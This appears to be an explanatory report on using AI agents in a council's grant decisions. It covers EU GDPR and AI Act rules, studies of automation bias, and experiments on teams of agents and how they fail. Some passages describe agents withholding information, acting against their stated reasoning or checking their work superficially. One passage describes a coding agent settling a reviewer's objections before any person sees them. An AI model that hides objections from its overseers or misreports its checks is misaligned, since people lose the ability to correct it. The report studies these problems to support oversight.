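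Such an explanation could help in the grant office. A woman who read "we counted your income as £2,100, and the limit is £1,800" would probably notice that £700 of it was back pay.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new wording would allow an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would mainly help lenders and other businesses. A council that gives out grants has no contract with the applicants, so it would still need a law or their consent to automate its decisions.

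The GDPR amendments are not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament must still adopt its position before the two sides can negotiate, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera* (2026) reports that members of the Parliament had tabled 1,840 amendments by August and that the lead negotiators were aiming for committee votes before February 2027. Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it.

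### Four ways out of the high-risk category

The EU's AI Act addresses the same problem through rules for suppliers, which it calls *providers*. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. Suppliers of high-risk systems must meet requirements in areas such as accuracy and human oversight. Article 6(3) lets a supplier exempt a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The system must meet at least one of four conditions.

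The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interprets these conditions with many examples. The public could comment until 23 June, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means, but they are the best available indication of how regulators will read it.

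The draft counts housing benefits among the essential ones, so hardship grants for rent would very probably qualify. Having an official at the end of the process can help to show that a tool only prepares or tidies up her work, but the Commission says a supplier cannot escape the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement.

The Act's examples of a **narrow procedural task** are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting documents into categories and detecting duplicates. The extraction agent fits this description if it copies a wage from a payslip into the right box, but less well if it has to decide whether a £200 loan from a sister counts as income. The draft excludes value judgements about data that matter to the decision, along with scores, rankings and labels such as "useful".

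Copying errors can also be serious, as when the agent records a weekly wage as a monthly one. The draft allows for some remaining risk in an exempt system and does not require a separate assessment of how much. A supplier could therefore meet the condition with an agent whose mistakes regularly cause people to lose their grants.

**Improving completed human work.** A person must have finished an activity that led to a result, which the tool may refine but not materially change. The letter-drafting agent could qualify if the official has made her decision and written down her reasons, and the agent puts them into plain language. If she only clicks "refuse" and the agent supplies the reasons, it seems to have no human work to improve. An agent that checks her finished decision for contradictions would probably qualify, but one that proposes a substantially different decision would not.

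**Detecting patterns in past decisions.** The council might use an agent to search last year's files for refusals in months with back pay. The draft gives the similar example of a system that analyses officials' completed eligibility checks for quality assurance and reporting. The agent may point out how a decision differs from earlier ones, but it must not propose a result in a live case. If someone reconsiders the refusal, the review must cover everything the official originally considered as well as the agent's finding.

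**A preparatory task.** Searching, indexing and linking are typical examples. The rule-finding agent could qualify if it gives the official the general rules on hardship grants. It would probably lose the exemption if it told her that this applicant was over the limit, because a specific evaluation of the case plays a decisive role. The draft often draws the line between two tools that would look similar on the official's screen:

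| Task | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the law | Giving references to relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines | Answering legal questions about one applicant's eligibility |
| Checking applications | Returning incomplete forms | Flagging possible irregularities or fraud for investigation |
| Handling documents | Filing them in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling them as useful or less useful |
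| Describing the applicant | Answering factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Predicting fraud or long-term dependency |

On this view, it would be risky for the grant office to mark some cases for close reading, even though the official still decides all of them. The Commission reasons that a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

### Summaries, profiling and chains

The summarising agent is the hardest to classify. The draft exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits, provided that the handler also reviews the relevant information in the reports. But offices buy such tools largely so that their staff can read less. The official with 40 files to decide had time to read only five in full, so that condition would not be met for the other 35.

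I don't think the draft's treatment of summaries is right even when the official has more time.

Rickman found that one model's summaries of care records described men and women differently when the notes were the same. An official who reads the summary before the file may look in the file mainly for what the summary led her to expect.

A system that carries out *profiling* always counts as high-risk if its use is on the list, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation, reliability or behaviour, for example. Recording an applicant's age or household size isn't profiling in itself, but predicting whether she will fall into arrears again almost certainly is, and so is assessing whether a man was reckless to lend his savings to his brother. The rule also protects staff. The agent that searches old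 decisions would lose its exemption if it began rating officials on their generosity, because it would then be profiling them.

Even if each agent in the grant office meets one of the conditions on its own, the Commission would still assess them together. Under the draft, which explicitly mentions agentic systems, the whole arrangement is one high-risk system if the agents' joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. Otherwise a supplier could avoid the rules by splitting one eligibility tool into four harmless-looking pieces. A component can stay exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the chain that influences the decision.

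In the grant office, the extraction agent supplies the applicant's income, the rule-finding agent uses it to choose the limit, and the summary shows both. The official can then see that the applicant is over the limit, although no agent was asked to assess her eligibility. The chain as a whole would very likely be high-risk.

The draft is less clear about looser combinations. It exempts tools that translate applications or summarise documents, but a council might well use both kinds on the same file. One passage removes the exemption only if the joint output matters to the decision, while another could be read as removing it from any tool in an agentic system. The final guidelines would be more useful if they included a worked example with three or four exempt tools used in a row.

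Suppliers assess their own systems, document the assessment and register exempt systems in an EU database. Authorities can check these claims and impose penalties if a supplier misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But a council might buy a translation tool, a document reader and a summariser from three companies that don't know about one another. The Commission warns that a customer who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the supplier's obligations. The council could therefore become the supplier of a high-risk system by connecting three products that were each properly exempt.

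### The dates after the Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a separate Omnibus for AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Delays in writing technical standards were one reason. By October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which is updated as the law changes. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the remaining standards are ready.

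Systems already in use before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, according to the Commission. A council that installed its agents in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years to comply, while one that installed them in January 2028 would have to comply immediately. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to both councils.

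### What counts as a real decision

If the grant office's chain is high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act requires its supplier to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

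European data protection authorities had described a similar standard for Article 22 in 2018. In their view, human involvement must be more than token. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

An official can have all of these powers and rarely use them. A trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), suggests that training doesn't solve this. The researchers randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI to two groups of 22. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for one group and none for the other.

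Doctors in the group with planted errors averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If scores in the three error-free cases were unaffected, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. The doctors could ignore the recommendations and use other sources, so they had most of the powers that Article 14 lists. But the trial was small, and most offices would not tolerate an assistant that is wrong half the time. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

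Evidence from public administration is more mixed. For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice attributed to an algorithm than the same advice attributed to a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made them warier. It is reassuring that participants did not defer more to the algorithm, but people could still defer too much to both.

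In another trial, working with AI improved clinicians' diagnostic scores. Everett and colleagues, in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), randomly assigned 70 clinicians either to see a language model's opinion on each case first or to give their own assessment before seeing it. In both groups, the model then wrote a comparison of where the two opinions agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

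The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, so asking clinicians to commit to an answer first may not reduce accuracy much. It also leaves a record of what they thought before the AI could influence them, which would help anyone trying to establish who made the decision. The AI improved the clinicians' work in the trial, but the model scored 90% on its own, so there is no sign that the clinicians improved on its answers. The result was similar for the doctors who edited g-AMIE's drafts.

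These studies suggest that a council shouldn't judge its officials' independence by how often they agree with the agents. An official who refuses 97 of 100 applicants marked "appears ineligible" may be following the label, or she may have read every file and found that the agent was usually right. Low agreement doesn't prove careful review either, since she could be overruling good advice at random. Asking officials directly, as AAAI asked its committee members, relies on people knowing what has influenced them.

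The council could test how much the label influences officials by running an experiment on closed cases. It could remove the original decisions from 200 borderline files, randomly label half "appears eligible" and half "appears ineligible", and give them to officials who have not seen them before. If the officials refused 70% of the files labelled "appears ineligible" and 30% of those labelled "appears eligible", the label would be shifting the refusal rate by about 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 13. It would then be hard to argue that the officials alone were deciding such cases.

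If the rates were 52% and 48%, the label would have little visible effect, although a test of this size could miss an effect of 10 points. Officials might also read more carefully because they knew it was a test. The council would need to give them the same few minutes per file as on an ordinary day.

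## An experiment on 260 set-ups: when splitting helps and when it multiplies errors

The Commission's draft guidelines would treat several agents as one system if their joint output influences a decision. A council that connects agents this way would also want to know whether their joint output is better than a single agent's. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents on the same tasks.

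The researchers, most of them at Google, used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring the results. They tried each model in five arrangements:

- A single agent works alone and can refer back to what it has read and done.
- In an *independent* team, three agents work without any contact, and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them.
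- In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator divides the work among three agents, checks what they return and can start another round, up to five in all.
- In a *decentralised* team, three agents debate their findings over three rounds and settle on an answer.
- A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also send messages to one another.

A set-up is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. There would have been 270, but Anthropic withdrew one of its models before the researchers ran the last two benchmarks, which left 260. All arrangements had the same tools and task instructions. According to the paper, they also had the same average budget of 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per attempt.

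None of the set-ups included a person, and none of the teams was a fixed chain like the grant office's, where each agent does a different step. The results apply most directly to an office that has added an orchestrator.

### Researching a merger and building a wall

| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 5 | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
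| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 3 | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks such as e-mail and calendars) | 16 | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (running a computer by typed commands) | 2 | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 7 | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
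| PlanCraft (making items in the game Minecraft) | 4 | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The percentage changes are relative. On the finance questions, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 28 percentage points. On PlanCraft, independent teams lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

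Kim and colleagues compared records of individual runs to explain the two extremes. A single agent with a question about a merger searched one source after another, starting with the news and then the company's filings, but searched too narrowly. In another run, an orchestrator gave news and regulation to one agent, the filings to a second and the effects on the business to a third. The three agents worked without having to wait for each other, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

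In PlanCraft, a single agent that had to make a diorite wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were pointless, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory. The team spent much of its budget on messages about them.

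Teams plausibly help when the parts of a task don't depend on one another, but two contrasting benchmarks can't establish a general rule. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score and estimated that teams start to do harm at about 0.40. But the finance questions, where teams helped most, score 0.407, close to PlanCraft's 0.419. The researchers had also adjusted the scores to fit the teams' results, so the scores aren't an independent test.

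### Was the budget equal?

An equal budget puts teams at a disadvantage, because every message between agents uses tokens that a single agent could use on the task. According to Kim and colleagues, PlanCraft agents used most of their tokens to keep track of the game before exchanging any messages. The 70% loss may therefore be partly an effect of the cap, which an organisation that can afford more tokens might never reach. The cap is also low, allowing about 3,600 words of reasoning for finance questions that take an expert 15 to 30 minutes each.

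However, the paper's other figures make it doubtful that the budgets were equal. A single agent could take at most ten steps. A centralised team could take up to 45, with three agents each taking up to three steps in each of five rounds. On average, single agents took 7.2 turns and centralised teams took 27.7. If both used 4,800 tokens, the team had about 173 tokens per turn and the single agent had 667.

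Centralised teams and single agents succeeded almost equally often, at 46.3% and 46.6%. Yet the paper reports about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents, which would mean that the teams used about three times as many tokens. If the token budgets were equal, the experiment handicapped the teams by leaving each agent few tokens to reason with. If they weren't, the teams used three times as many tokens and did no better on average, which is a stronger result for single agents than the paper claims.

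### An equation for choosing an arrangement

Kim and colleagues used their results to fit an equation that predicts a set-up's success rate. Its 20 parameters cover the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score on the task, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages.

To cross-validate the equation, they divided the set-ups into five groups, fitted the equation to four of them, used it to predict the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every group. The resulting R² was 0.373. An R² of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 would mean that the equation did no better than always guessing the average. At 0.373, the typical error is about 21% smaller than with guessing the average.

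A version with only four parameters, based on the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached 0.360, so all the coordination measures together added very little. The full equation has the worst Akaike information criterion of the four versions in the paper, although the caption describes it as the best. This criterion penalises extra parameters, and lower is better.

The equation is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting success rates. It identified the best arrangement for 87% of the set-ups that the researchers had held back, compared with 20% for a random choice. But the researchers had fitted it to other set-ups on the same benchmarks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark remains difficult, and a council's grant applications would be one.

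### The 45% threshold and the penalty for tools

The paper's best-known advice is to be wary of adding agents once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, the small model GPT-5 nano fixed 5% of the faults working alone and 35% in a centralised team, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 70% alone and at most 55% in any team. A strong agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to correct, as Google found when doctors edited g-AMIE's drafts, but the team still has to do the extra work of coordinating.

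The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the paper suggests. The relevant term in the equation tests whether extra agents help less as the single agent's score rises. In the basic analysis, its *p*-value is 0.004, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong in about four of 1,000 such studies. That analysis treats all 260 set-ups as independent evidence, but set-ups on the same benchmark tend to be similar. When the researchers allowed for this, the *p*-value rose to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05.

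Kim and colleagues nonetheless call the finding their most robust, citing a *p*-value of 0.004 that remained significant after the correction. But that *p*-value is for a different term, which shows only that success rates are generally higher on tasks that a single agent also does well. The 45% threshold has even weaker support, because it is the ratio of two coefficients, one of which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

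The researchers report that the threshold separated gains from losses in 94% of 16 cases on the two benchmarks they added later. Comparing each single agent's published score with the best of its four teams' scores gives the same figure. Each score rests on only 20 tasks, so chance tends to produce results that fit the threshold. If a single agent happens to do badly, at least one of the four teams will probably score higher, and if it happens to do well, all four may score lower.

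The results give even less support for a penalty on tasks with many tools. Workbench has 16 tools, the most of any benchmark, and decentralised teams did slightly better on it than single agents. The paper bases the penalty on a term that multiplies the number of tools by *efficiency*, which is success relative to the number of turns. The term is negative and single agents are the most efficient arrangement, so by itself it lowers their predicted score on tasks with many tools, the reverse of the paper's interpretation. The term also loses significance once the researchers allow for similarities within benchmarks (*p* = 0.205). Each benchmark has its own number of tools, so the study can't separate the effect of tools from the other differences between office tasks and Minecraft.

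### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralised teams by 4.4. If these factors multiply the failure rate, as they seem to, a task that one agent gets wrong 5% of the time would go wrong 86% of the time in an independent team.

The success rates in the same study rule this out. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, so a team that failed every time would have failed only 1.87 times as often. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often.

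The larger figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in traces (records of what the agents wrote and did). The paper gives no formula for these estimates. It reports the ratio of failure rates separately, at about 1.1 to 1.3.

Amplification also shows no clear link with success in the researchers' own equation once the equation accounts for the other measures (coefficient 0.014, *p* = 0.658). A related term suggests that amplification does more harm where single agents score well. But the paper uses one fixed amplification value per arrangement across all six benchmarks. With only five different values, the equation provides little evidence about amplification either way.

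The traces show why a checking step would help. An orchestrator that reads all the results before combining them can notice that two of them conflict or that one has left something out. Agents in independent teams overlooked information they needed in 24.1% of cases and contradicted themselves in 16.8%. In centralised teams, the figures were 8.3% and 9.1%. Checks and debates in the three kinds of team other than independent ones cut factual errors by an average of 22.7%. They also made new mistakes possible, such as misread messages, which occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. These new mistakes may be one reason why centralised teams completed no more tasks than single agents, despite making fewer factual errors.

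Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, applies the arithmetic of unchecked chains, again with independent errors, to a job that *n* agents divide among themselves. If each part is wrong with probability *p*, the job fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *np*.

A team of *n* agents fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. If a checker catches a fraction *d* of the mistakes, the limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*) times.

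In Banu's example, three agents each write part of a software update and each is wrong 10% of the time. The update fails 27.1% of the time, 2.71 times the rate for one agent. If a reviewer catches half of the mistakes, each part is wrong 5% of the time and the update fails 14.3% of the time, 1.43 times the single-agent rate. To match the single-agent rate of 10%, the reviewer would have to catch about 65% of the mistakes and introduce none.

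The independent teams in the experiment had three agents, so under this model they could have failed at most three times as often as one agent. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure extra work, not failures, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that orchestrators catch about three-quarters of all mistakes. Banu also warns against reading the figures as estimates of *n* or *d*, because they average over very different tasks.

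Banu's example also gives the single agent an advantage, since it has only one part to get wrong. An agent that wrote all three parts, with the same 10% risk for each, would also fail 27.1% of the time. In the model, the risk of failure grows with the number of unchecked parts, whoever writes them. Splitting the work among agents adds to the risk only if it makes the parts harder to get right, for example because one agent doesn't know what another has decided.

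### Context lost between agents

When the steps of a task must be done in order, each agent depends on what the previous one passes on. Banu uses a standard result from information theory to show that an agent's message can't contain more information about a step than the agent itself had. It can contain as much if it includes everything that matters, but agents usually pass on summaries.

The receiving agent then has to reconstruct what is missing. In another of Banu's examples, one agent fixes a software fault in three steps using 100 tokens each, 300 in total. Splitting the work among three agents adds two handoffs, each using 25 tokens for the message and 20 for reconstruction, which raises the total to 390. The extra 90 tokens are wasted unless one of the three agents can find out or do something that the single agent couldn't.

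Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, based its case against teams of agents on this loss of context. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines an orchestrator that has to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. It asks one agent for the background and another for the bird. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that doesn't move as it should. A final agent has to combine them.

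Sending both agents the original request might not be enough. In real work, the request usually follows a long conversation, and the orchestrator may have looked things up before dividing the task. Any detail from that conversation or research could change what a part of the task means. Yan therefore recommends sharing the full record of an agent's work instead of single messages.

Even then, two agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices. One may draw the bird in a cartoon style while the other makes a realistic background, and neither has made a mistake. Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. No instruction can settle all of these decisions beforehand, because the writer doesn't yet know which will come up.

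Yan's default is a single agent that does the whole task. If the record grows too long for the model, another model can compress it into the main events and decisions, although Yan admits that this is hard to get right. The post contains no measurements, but it gives a real example. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe a change and a small one rewrite the file. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description. By 2025, a single model more often did both steps.

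Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) appeared the next day and argued for teams of agents. In Anthropic's research tool, a lead agent plans an investigation and other agents search in parallel. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. If several agents each read a large body of material and pass on only the important parts, the lead agent can use far more than would fit into one window. In Anthropic's own tests, teams did especially well on broad questions with several independent lines of inquiry.

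Anthropic reported that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Because Anthropic's design works partly by using more tokens, Kim and colleagues' equal budget is a poor test of its claim. On BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark closest to Anthropic's tool, centralised teams did only 0.2% better than single agents. A fair test would also give a single agent the larger budget and see whether it could use the extra tokens well.

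The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Kellogg (2025) pointed out on social media that Anthropic was writing about research, which divides well, and Cognition about code, where the parts share a context. Two agents writing parts of one program can spoil each other's work, which isn't a risk when they only read different company filings. Yan's post also described a sensible use of a second agent in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, where the second agent usually just answered a question and wrote no code. This arrangement also kept its searches out of the main agent's record.

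### What the two companies have written since

In April 2026, Cognition reported that some teams of agents now worked well in its products. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) still advises against letting several agents write at once. In the successful designs, one agent writes while others advise or criticize.

One of them pairs Devin with a reviewing agent, which finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes. About 58% of these are serious, such as errors in logic or security holes. The review works best when the reviewer knows nothing of Devin's earlier work, which seems to conflict with the advice to share everything. Yan's explanation is that a reviewer that starts from the code can question an instruction that Devin simply followed, and that models reason less well as their context grows. The reviewer also reads the code itself, so it isn't limited to what Devin would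 have put in a summary.

Cognition sells both agents, and Yan doesn't state how many of the reviewer's warnings were false or how many bugs Devin would have found by checking its own work again. The arrangement also lets Devin decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on, using the information it has about what the user wants, and the two agents settle most of the findings before a person opens the changes. Devin may have good grounds for dismissing a warning, but the work under review is its own. A person who sees only the settled version may never learn of a serious objection unless the builder adds a list of the warnings Devin rejected.

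In another design, a cheaper model does the work and consults a stronger one for advice. Cognition found this disappointing at first, because the cheaper model was poor at identifying when it needed help and what to ask. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small test of mixed teams, where centralised teams did better with the strong model among the workers than as orchestrator. The differences were only two to five percentage points on 100 tasks. Both findings suggest that a builder with money for one strong model should use it as a worker rather than as an adviser or orchestrator.

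Cognition also lets one Devin manage others on larger projects. The managing agents tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they hadn't read, and they assumed that the other agents had the same information they did. Agents didn't, by default, pass on discoveries that other agents needed. Yan reports that each problem took dedicated work and that none is fully solved. He notes that well-publicised projects in which many agents built a web browser or a compiler had a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

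Anthropic has become more cautious about teams of agents. In January 2026, its guide *Building multi-agent systems* warned that some developers had spent months building elaborate teams, then found that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. The guide recommends using several agents in three situations: when irrelevant material would clutter one agent's context, when parts of the work can run in parallel, and when a part needs specialised tools or instructions. According to the guide, a team uses three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent.

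The guide also advises builders to divide work by the context each part needs, which can conflict with giving every agent one job. In the grant office, the agent that extracts the income and the agent that writes the summary both need to understand the same application. Under this advice, one agent might do both, so it would know about the back pay when it wrote the summary. But the office could no longer test the two steps separately or give each one only the access it needs. In October 2026, Anthropic went further and introduced a guide on merging helper agents back into the main one, which it said can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

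### Results with newer models

If better models need less help, the advantage of teams should shrink over time. Kim and colleagues tested their five arrangements on BrowseComp-Plus with three models they had not used to fit the equation.

| Model | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% | 35% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% | 40% | 44% |
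| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% | 36% | 40% |

The best teams gained 14 percentage points with each Gemini model and three with GPT-5.2, compared with an average of about three among the older models. Teams were therefore still useful for searching the web with stronger models. All three models have the same score for general ability, so the single agent's result on the task seems to be a better guide to how much a team will help. With 100 tasks per set-up, the three-point gain could easily be due to chance. For all three models, the equation wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would be best.

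*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compares five ways of coordinating agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The agents made forecasts on 100 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. All the events were decided after the model's training data ended, and the agents could not search the web.

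Earlier comparisons have been criticized for often giving teams more tools or material than the single agents they competed with, so a better result might have come from the extra information. To address this, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov gave all five arrangements the same model, tools and instructions and limited the length of each response. They let the total amount of computing vary and took it into account when comparing the arrangements. Two arrangements offered the best accuracy for the computing they used. No difference in accuracy between any two arrangements remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

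With 100 questions, the test could miss a modest difference. It also removed one of the main reasons for using a team, since agents that share a model and can't look anything up have little new to tell one another. The test can't show how Opus 4.6 would do on a task like the finance questions, where each agent reads documents that the others haven't seen.

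## How chained agents fail: evidence from more than 1,600 recorded runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines what went wrong in failed runs, which success rates like those in Kim and colleagues' experiment don't show. It collects more than 1,600 recorded runs from seven frameworks, which are ready-made programs for running a team of agents. Two of them, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. Others, such as AG2 and Microsoft's Magentic-One, are for more general use.

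All the tasks came from benchmarks and included writing small programs, solving maths problems and operating simulated phone apps. The frameworks failed between 41% and 87% of the time, but they were tested on different tasks, so the rates can't be used to rank them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov mistakenly cite the same range as the rate at which such systems fail "in production", although nobody was using the results of these runs.

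### Fourteen types of failure

In Cemri and colleagues' study, six expert annotators read 150 traces, many of them thousands of lines long, without a preset list of failures. They noted what had gone wrong and grouped their notes into types. Three annotators then applied the resulting list separately to 15 traces, five at a time, and discussed their disagreements between rounds.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If two annotators agree on a fraction *a* of their decisions and chance alone would produce a fraction *c*, then

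κ = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

Most traces lack most types of failure, so two people who usually answer "no" will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this. If chance agreement were 80%, the reported kappa of 0.88 would require actual agreement of almost 98%. Trained people can therefore apply the definitions consistently, at least after discussing them, though 15 traces are a small test.

OpenAI's o1 language model labelled the rest of the collection using the definitions and some worked examples. Its agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had also marked 83% of the failures it reported. The labels are accurate enough to show which types of failure are common, but a few false alarms could easily distort the figures for rare ones.

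| Group | Type of failure | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design (44.2%) | Ignoring a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
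| | Not asking when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information another agent needs | 0.8% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Ending the task too early | 6.2% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

These are shares of labels, and one run can have several labels, so the table doesn't show that verification problems caused 23.5% of failed runs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives slightly different shares for the three groups (41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%), based on an analysis of about 200 traces, but the order of the groups is the same.

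Agents rarely acted outside their roles, which is mildly reassuring about boundary drift. But the benchmarks gave them little power to misuse, and the runs didn't include an official who might gradually come to rely on the agents' output.

Later work with a newer model suggests that models still miss failures when they label traces. For *MASIF* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro searched 1,048 of the same traces and 780 new ones for a different category, "implicit failures". In a human audit, two annotators found 21 more across 11 traces. Only five of the 21 were found by both, so people missed some too. The study had also excluded traces from the original collection whose outcomes couldn't be verified or that couldn't be reproduced.

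### A word game, a login and a chess program

In one example from the first group, researchers asked ChatDev to write a version of Wordle, in which players guess a five-letter word that changes every day. ChatDev wrote a game with a small fixed list of words. The researchers then ruled out a fixed list and asked for a new random word each day, but ChatDev used a fixed list again and made new errors. The clearer request was not enough because its agents didn't carry the requirement through to the finished program.

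In an example from the second group, a supervisor agent had a phone agent try to log in to an app. The phone agent had the app's documentation, which showed that the username had to be in a different form. It reported that the login had failed but didn't mention the username format, and the supervisor didn't ask for the reason. They repeated the attempt until the task failed. Together, the agents had all the information needed to log in, and exchanging one more sentence would probably have been enough.

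ChatDev also wrote a chess program that passed its review phases but failed when it ran. The reviewing agents had made superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but hadn't tested the program against the rules of chess. The final tests on the ICLR agent's feedback had a similar weakness, since they didn't check whether the feedback was true.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) treats the three groups as a guide to when people should check a workflow: when writing the tasks and roles, at the handoffs, and when deciding what counts as finished. The grant office puts its only named person near the end. She can refuse to sign a bad summary, but she may not know that no agent was assigned the back pay. The paper also argues that checks on each component can't replace a check on the whole system.

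### Repairs that kept the same model

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the frameworks. In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended its discussion with the chief executive agent before they had covered all the requirements. The researchers rewrote the roles so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, and told the reviewing agents to look for unusual cases specific to the task. Separately, they changed the workflow so that ChatDev kept revising until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that all review comments were resolved, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds.

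One repair to AG2, which was solving maths problems, added a verification section to the instructions. The other divided the work among a problem solver, a programmer and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the discussion.

| Framework and tasks | Original | Clearer instructions | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short coding exercises) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
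| AG2 with GPT-4, maths | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, maths | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

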